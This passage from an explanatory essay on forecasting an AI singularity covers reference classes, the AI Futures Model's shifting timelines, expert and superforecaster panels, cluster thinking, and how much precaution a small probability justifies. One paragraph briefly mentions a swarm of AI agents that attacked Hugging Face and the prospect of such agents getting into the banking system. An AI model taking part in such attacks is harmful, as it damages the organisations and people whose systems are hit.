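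| Reference class | Starting chance | After the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps in growth, counted in years | 0.2% | 2% |
| A hundred failed predictions of doom | 1% | 9% |
| General-purpose technologies | 4% | 29% |
| Jumps in growth, counted in doublings | 4% | 30% |
| Four failed technological apocalypses | 17% | 67% |

Two people who agree about the evidence could still end up at 2% and 67% if they start from different reference classes. No class is clearly the right one, and a forecaster who reports only the class that suits her conclusion hides most of her uncertainty. However, all of the classes give a starting point well below one half.

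### Which steps the short forecasts support

Experts have underestimated AI for two years, which is a reason to trust the optimists mainly on step 1, rather than on the singularity itself, because the questions the optimists got right were about benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. Step 2 also gains a little support, because Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

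The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than people who expected it later.

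Steps 4 to 6 are also a different kind of question, a conditional one, since they assume that AI has already taken over AI research. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the things AI forecasting systems still have to prove they can handle, even though these systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

The effect on the total is therefore modest. The forecaster who gave each of the six steps a 70% chance arrived at 12%. If the record of 2025 and 2026 made her certain of step 1 and she left the others unchanged, her total would rise to 17%. To go much higher, she would need evidence about the later steps or a reason to think they share a cause with the first.

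Some of the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Once the institute has scored these eight-year forecasts, it can check whether the people who made accurate ones hold different views about the end of the century.

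## Reporting a forecast that rests on many uncertain steps

Forecasters can measure test scores, revenue and the pace of research at one company, but nobody can yet measure steps 4 to 6. To deal with this gap, some people who publish forecasts of a singularity simulate the steps and report a range of dates, some survey large groups of people, and some weigh many rough arguments against each other. A few decline to forecast the endpoint.

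### Simulating the steps

The best-known simulation is the AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. A forecaster gives it a range of plausible values for each of its 33 parameters, such as how fast AI is getting better at coding. The model samples from those ranges many times, as Carlsmith did for his premises, and each run gives a date for every milestone. If a milestone arrives before 2030 in 60% of the runs, the forecast is a 60% chance that it will arrive before 2030.

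In each run, AI first automates coding, then takes over judging which experiments are worth running, a skill the modellers call research taste. Better AI speeds up the research further. One milestone is the automated coder, when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This second milestone is close to step 3.

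At first the model dated the automated coder by extending METR's time horizons. This is the model whose date moved by two decades when one parameter changed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version subtracts 1 and assumes that the rest doubles every *T* months:

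months until the automated coder = *T* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The table changes one guess at a time, using other values from the same update.

| Guesses | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's central guesses | 4.2 | May 2028 |
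| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The date depends much more on the present uplift than on the uplift required. Kokotajlo's estimate of the present uplift is based partly on what staff report in surveys, and such reports have been unreliable.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* shows how easily readers can misread a date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later, as they said in a note added in November 2025. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives the event only a 30%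 chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the older model had. Much of the change came from the modellers expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that in January they put superintelligence at about 2034. It also quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many others had moved their dates later too.

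The dates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster growth in time horizons and the growing use of coding agents as reasons. In November, the main cause was METR's study of Anthropic.

| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
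| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. They admit that their model had not predicted what METR found. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, it had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The error came from their assumption about how much AI helps before it takes over, which they had made more cautious a year earlier.

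They responded partly by keeping only the runs in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But a run can match one observation because of an odd combination of parameter values, and then its later dates mean little. METR's figure is also uncertain. At the low end of its range, AI's own contribution would be only about a 1.24-fold speed-up, and filtering on that would keep quite different runs.

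Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence because several of the extrapolations use Anthropic's own figures. In August, Kokotajlo had been struck that three methods gave him almost the same date for the automated coder, but the forecasters conceded in the same update that their existing views might have biased their choice of parameters.

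### What critics say about the model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) acknowledges that a model with 33 parameters can be more accurate, but says it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions, fit past data too closely and be harder to understand. METR's own simple model, which Kwa published in February, has eight parameters. The larger model did not predict November's surprise despite its extra detail, though the smaller model's forecast now looks too slow as well.

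Naam objects to the data. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real tasks that AI can complete, a wider gap than he found for METR's chart. He notes that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to higher spending. If they are right, extending the trend would overstate the feedback from AI itself. Switching from time horizons to uplift partly addresses Naam's objection, since uplift is meant to describe real work, but researchers need better measurements of uplift than surveys can provide.

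The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which headlines tend to leave out. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it to 2028, the overall chance falls to 45%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, already puts it somewhat under 50%. He thinks the shift towards earlier dates is broadly right but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

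### Asking panels and markets

Instead of using a model, one can ask many informed people for their own dates, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the largest survey of AI researchers, held in 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the survey's date for the automation of all human jobs, 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Yet the two answers are 69 years apart, so at least one cannot be what the researchers really believed.

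In February, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence*. Neither date is for a singularity. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes Metaculus's definition of artificial general intelligence for requiring robotics, which lags behind, but not long independent work or original scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to automate research. Metaculus also seems to attract forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 25% chance that AI would meet the same definition by 2048.

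Answers also differ when researchers derive them indirectly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put the 2022 tournament's forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's model of how much computing power advanced AI would need. The superforecasters' inputs gave a median of 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' inputs gave a median of 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. Reporting only the medians would have hidden how uncertain both forecasts were.

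The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it can track how the same people's forecasts change. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's model did so the following September. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than the warnings from the heads of AI companies. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a report that gives only the panel's median leaves out both.

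The panel's launch also showed how a careful survey can be misreported. The institute had asked about a scenario by having panellists predict how others would later answer, but its report presented the result as the scenario's probability. A panellist who was certain that AI progress would end up exactly on the border between "moderate" and "rapid" would expect half the panel to choose each word, so she would answer 50% despite having no uncertainty about AI progress. A blogger called titotal explained the error, and the institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

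*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions written to test whether AI's help with AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion. These questions are more useful than another date for the endpoint, since some of the answers can be checked within a few years. The panel updated its AGI timelines in June, before METR's study of Anthropic, so those forecasts may already be out of date.

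### Capping an extreme argument

A forecaster can also refuse to let any single argument decide the answer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this approach cluster thinking in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). It means looking at a decision from several separate perspectives, working out what each implies, and giving more weight to those likely to survive further scrutiny. In sequence thinking, by contrast, a person makes a best guess at each question in a chain and accepts whatever conclusion follows.

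Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards colonising space. In sequence thinking, the number of future lives in space can be so large that the research charity still comes out ahead after he cuts its estimated value by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again. In cluster thinking, that calculation is one uncertain point in the research charity's favour, while the vaccination charity is the better organisation, has the support of experts and belongs to a type of charity with a better record. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight in cluster thinking than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as good.

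The same rule applies to a forecast. Suppose someone estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence by the end of 2035 starts from odds of 1 to 24, or 4%, the figure for general-purpose technologies. For each consideration, she then multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects how strongly it counts for or against this outcome. The factors here are illustrative.

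| Consideration | Factor | Factor with a cap of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A growth model fitted to this year's acceleration | 1,000 | 10 |
| Experts have underestimated AI for two years | 2 | 2 |
| AI does much worse on real work than on tests | ½ | ½ |
| Experiments may need more chips than companies can get | ½ | ½ |
| Superforecasters expect slower progress | ½ | ½ |
| Resulting probability | 91% | 9% |

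Because of the cap, she would still arrive at 9% if the growth model's factor were a million. Without it, the model would determine her forecast and the other four rows would have little effect.

The cap now matters a great deal, since a cap of 100 would give 51%. She can set it by estimating the chance that someone would produce a model this convincing even if no explosion were coming. A cap of 10 corresponds to a 10% chance, and a cap of 100 to a 1% chance, which is hard to defend when the best-known model's dates have moved by years within months. The cap is another form of the correction for a faulty argument, so she shouldn't apply both.

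Karnofsky defends cluster thinking for making good decisions and says it often leaves beliefs undecided. He thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it exposes every assumption and can lead to surprising conclusions. For the singularity, that suggests using the six steps to find out where people disagree and being more cautious about acting on the product of their probabilities. Giving an uncertain argument more weight requires reducing its uncertainty, and showing that nobody has found a flaw in it is not enough.

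### Forecasting only the next few years

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, says he doesn't know whether a singularity is near. He draws an analogy with a black hole, where gravity would tear a traveller apart before she reached the singularity at the centre. He worries less about the singularity than about what could happen on the way, such as a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face getting into the banking system.

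De Neufville does not think the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade is as high as 10%, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10%. De Neufville still thinks the world is unprepared for large numbers of intelligent agents, and supports Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

His approach lets readers check the forecast soon, and it fits the evidence that accuracy falls sharply after a few years. But it still involves forecasting much of the path to superintelligence, because de Neufville believes that humans will soon no longer be the most capable actors. He also writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people implicitly forecast whenever they make a decision. For example, a government deciding whether to build a power station that will run until 2060 is relying on some assumption about AI in 2060, even if nobody writes it down.

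### A model report

A forecaster who publishes a view of the endpoint can make it much easier to use by always stating a few things. The figures below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Endpoint | An intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence (steps 1 to 5), without any claim about unlimited power |
| Date | By the end of 2035 |
| Conditions | None: the figure includes the chance that governments or companies slow AI down |
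| Probability | 15% |
| Range | An 80% chance that the estimate will lie between 5% and 35% a year from now |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 50% that AI takes over AI research by the date |
| Step 4, if AI has taken over | 60% that each improvement then makes the next come sooner |
| Step 5, if that happens too | 50% that this lasts until superintelligence, by the date |
| Weakest step | Step 5, which has a low probability and very little evidence either way |
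| Would raise the estimate | AI takes over all the research at a leading company (to 30%) |
| Would lower it | Tests on small models turn out to be a poor guide to large ones, which cuts step 4 to 30% (to about 8%), or every leading company accepts a 90-day wait between generations, which cuts it to 20% (to 5%) |

The conditional forecasts multiply to the headline figure (50% × 60% × 50%), so a reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it and recalculate the result. Readers can also use them to work out in advance how the forecaster should react to news. If AI took over the research and the forecaster then raised the headline figure to 80%, readers could ask what else had changed.

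Much of the current debate lacks forecasts specific enough to score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saying there is "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. Some readers will take that as 5% and others as 40%, so nobody will be able to score it when the six months end in May. FutureSearch, which charts how researchers' forecasts change over time, notes that most of the famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them.

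Conditional forecasts about policy need care. Alexander points out that people who ask what would happen if a party won an election usually want to know what its victory would cause, which a conditional probability doesn't measure. For example, governments might pause AI development only after a terrible accident. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures with a pause than in those without one, even if every pause made the world safer.

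### How much precaution a small probability justifies

Someone who reports 15%, or 2%, has not yet said what anyone should do about it. A precaution pays for itself if

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Putting outside evaluators in every AI company would cost $1 billion and remove 1% of the risk, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 0.1%. A year's pause would cost $2 trillion and remove 20% of the risk, so the chance would have to be above 10%. Two people who put the chance at 2% and 15% can therefore agree about evaluators and disagree about a pause. People rarely need to settle the forecast before deciding on cheap precautions.

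People who favour strong precautions argue that some losses are too great to weigh in the usual way. Most homeowners insure against fire, although the chance of one in any year is well under 1% and they could rebuild afterwards. Humanity could not recover from extinction or learn from it. If the loss in the example were a thousand times larger, even the pause would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.01%. Lifland and colleagues, whose probabilities are far higher than that, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

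Critics object that, by this reasoning, any story with a tiny probability outweighs everything else people could do with the money once the loss is large enough, and there are many such stories. Karnofsky's cap is meant for such cases. Precautions also have dangers that belong in the same calculation, since a pause could delay cures or hand the lead to a less careful developer. Supporters can fairly reply that the probability for AI is not tiny, since even the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave about 1%. The objection is strongest against people who cite the size of the loss instead of defending their probability.

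The reported probability should not depend on the stakes. If a campaigner rounds 5% up to "likely" because the loss would be terrible, a planner who then multiplies that probability by the loss counts the loss twice. According to Mother Jones, even people in the AI safety community mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, though they take next year's risks seriously. Mowshowitz offers a test of plans that doesn't require agreement on a probability. He rejects any plan that assumes the world has longer than 2027, and any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.
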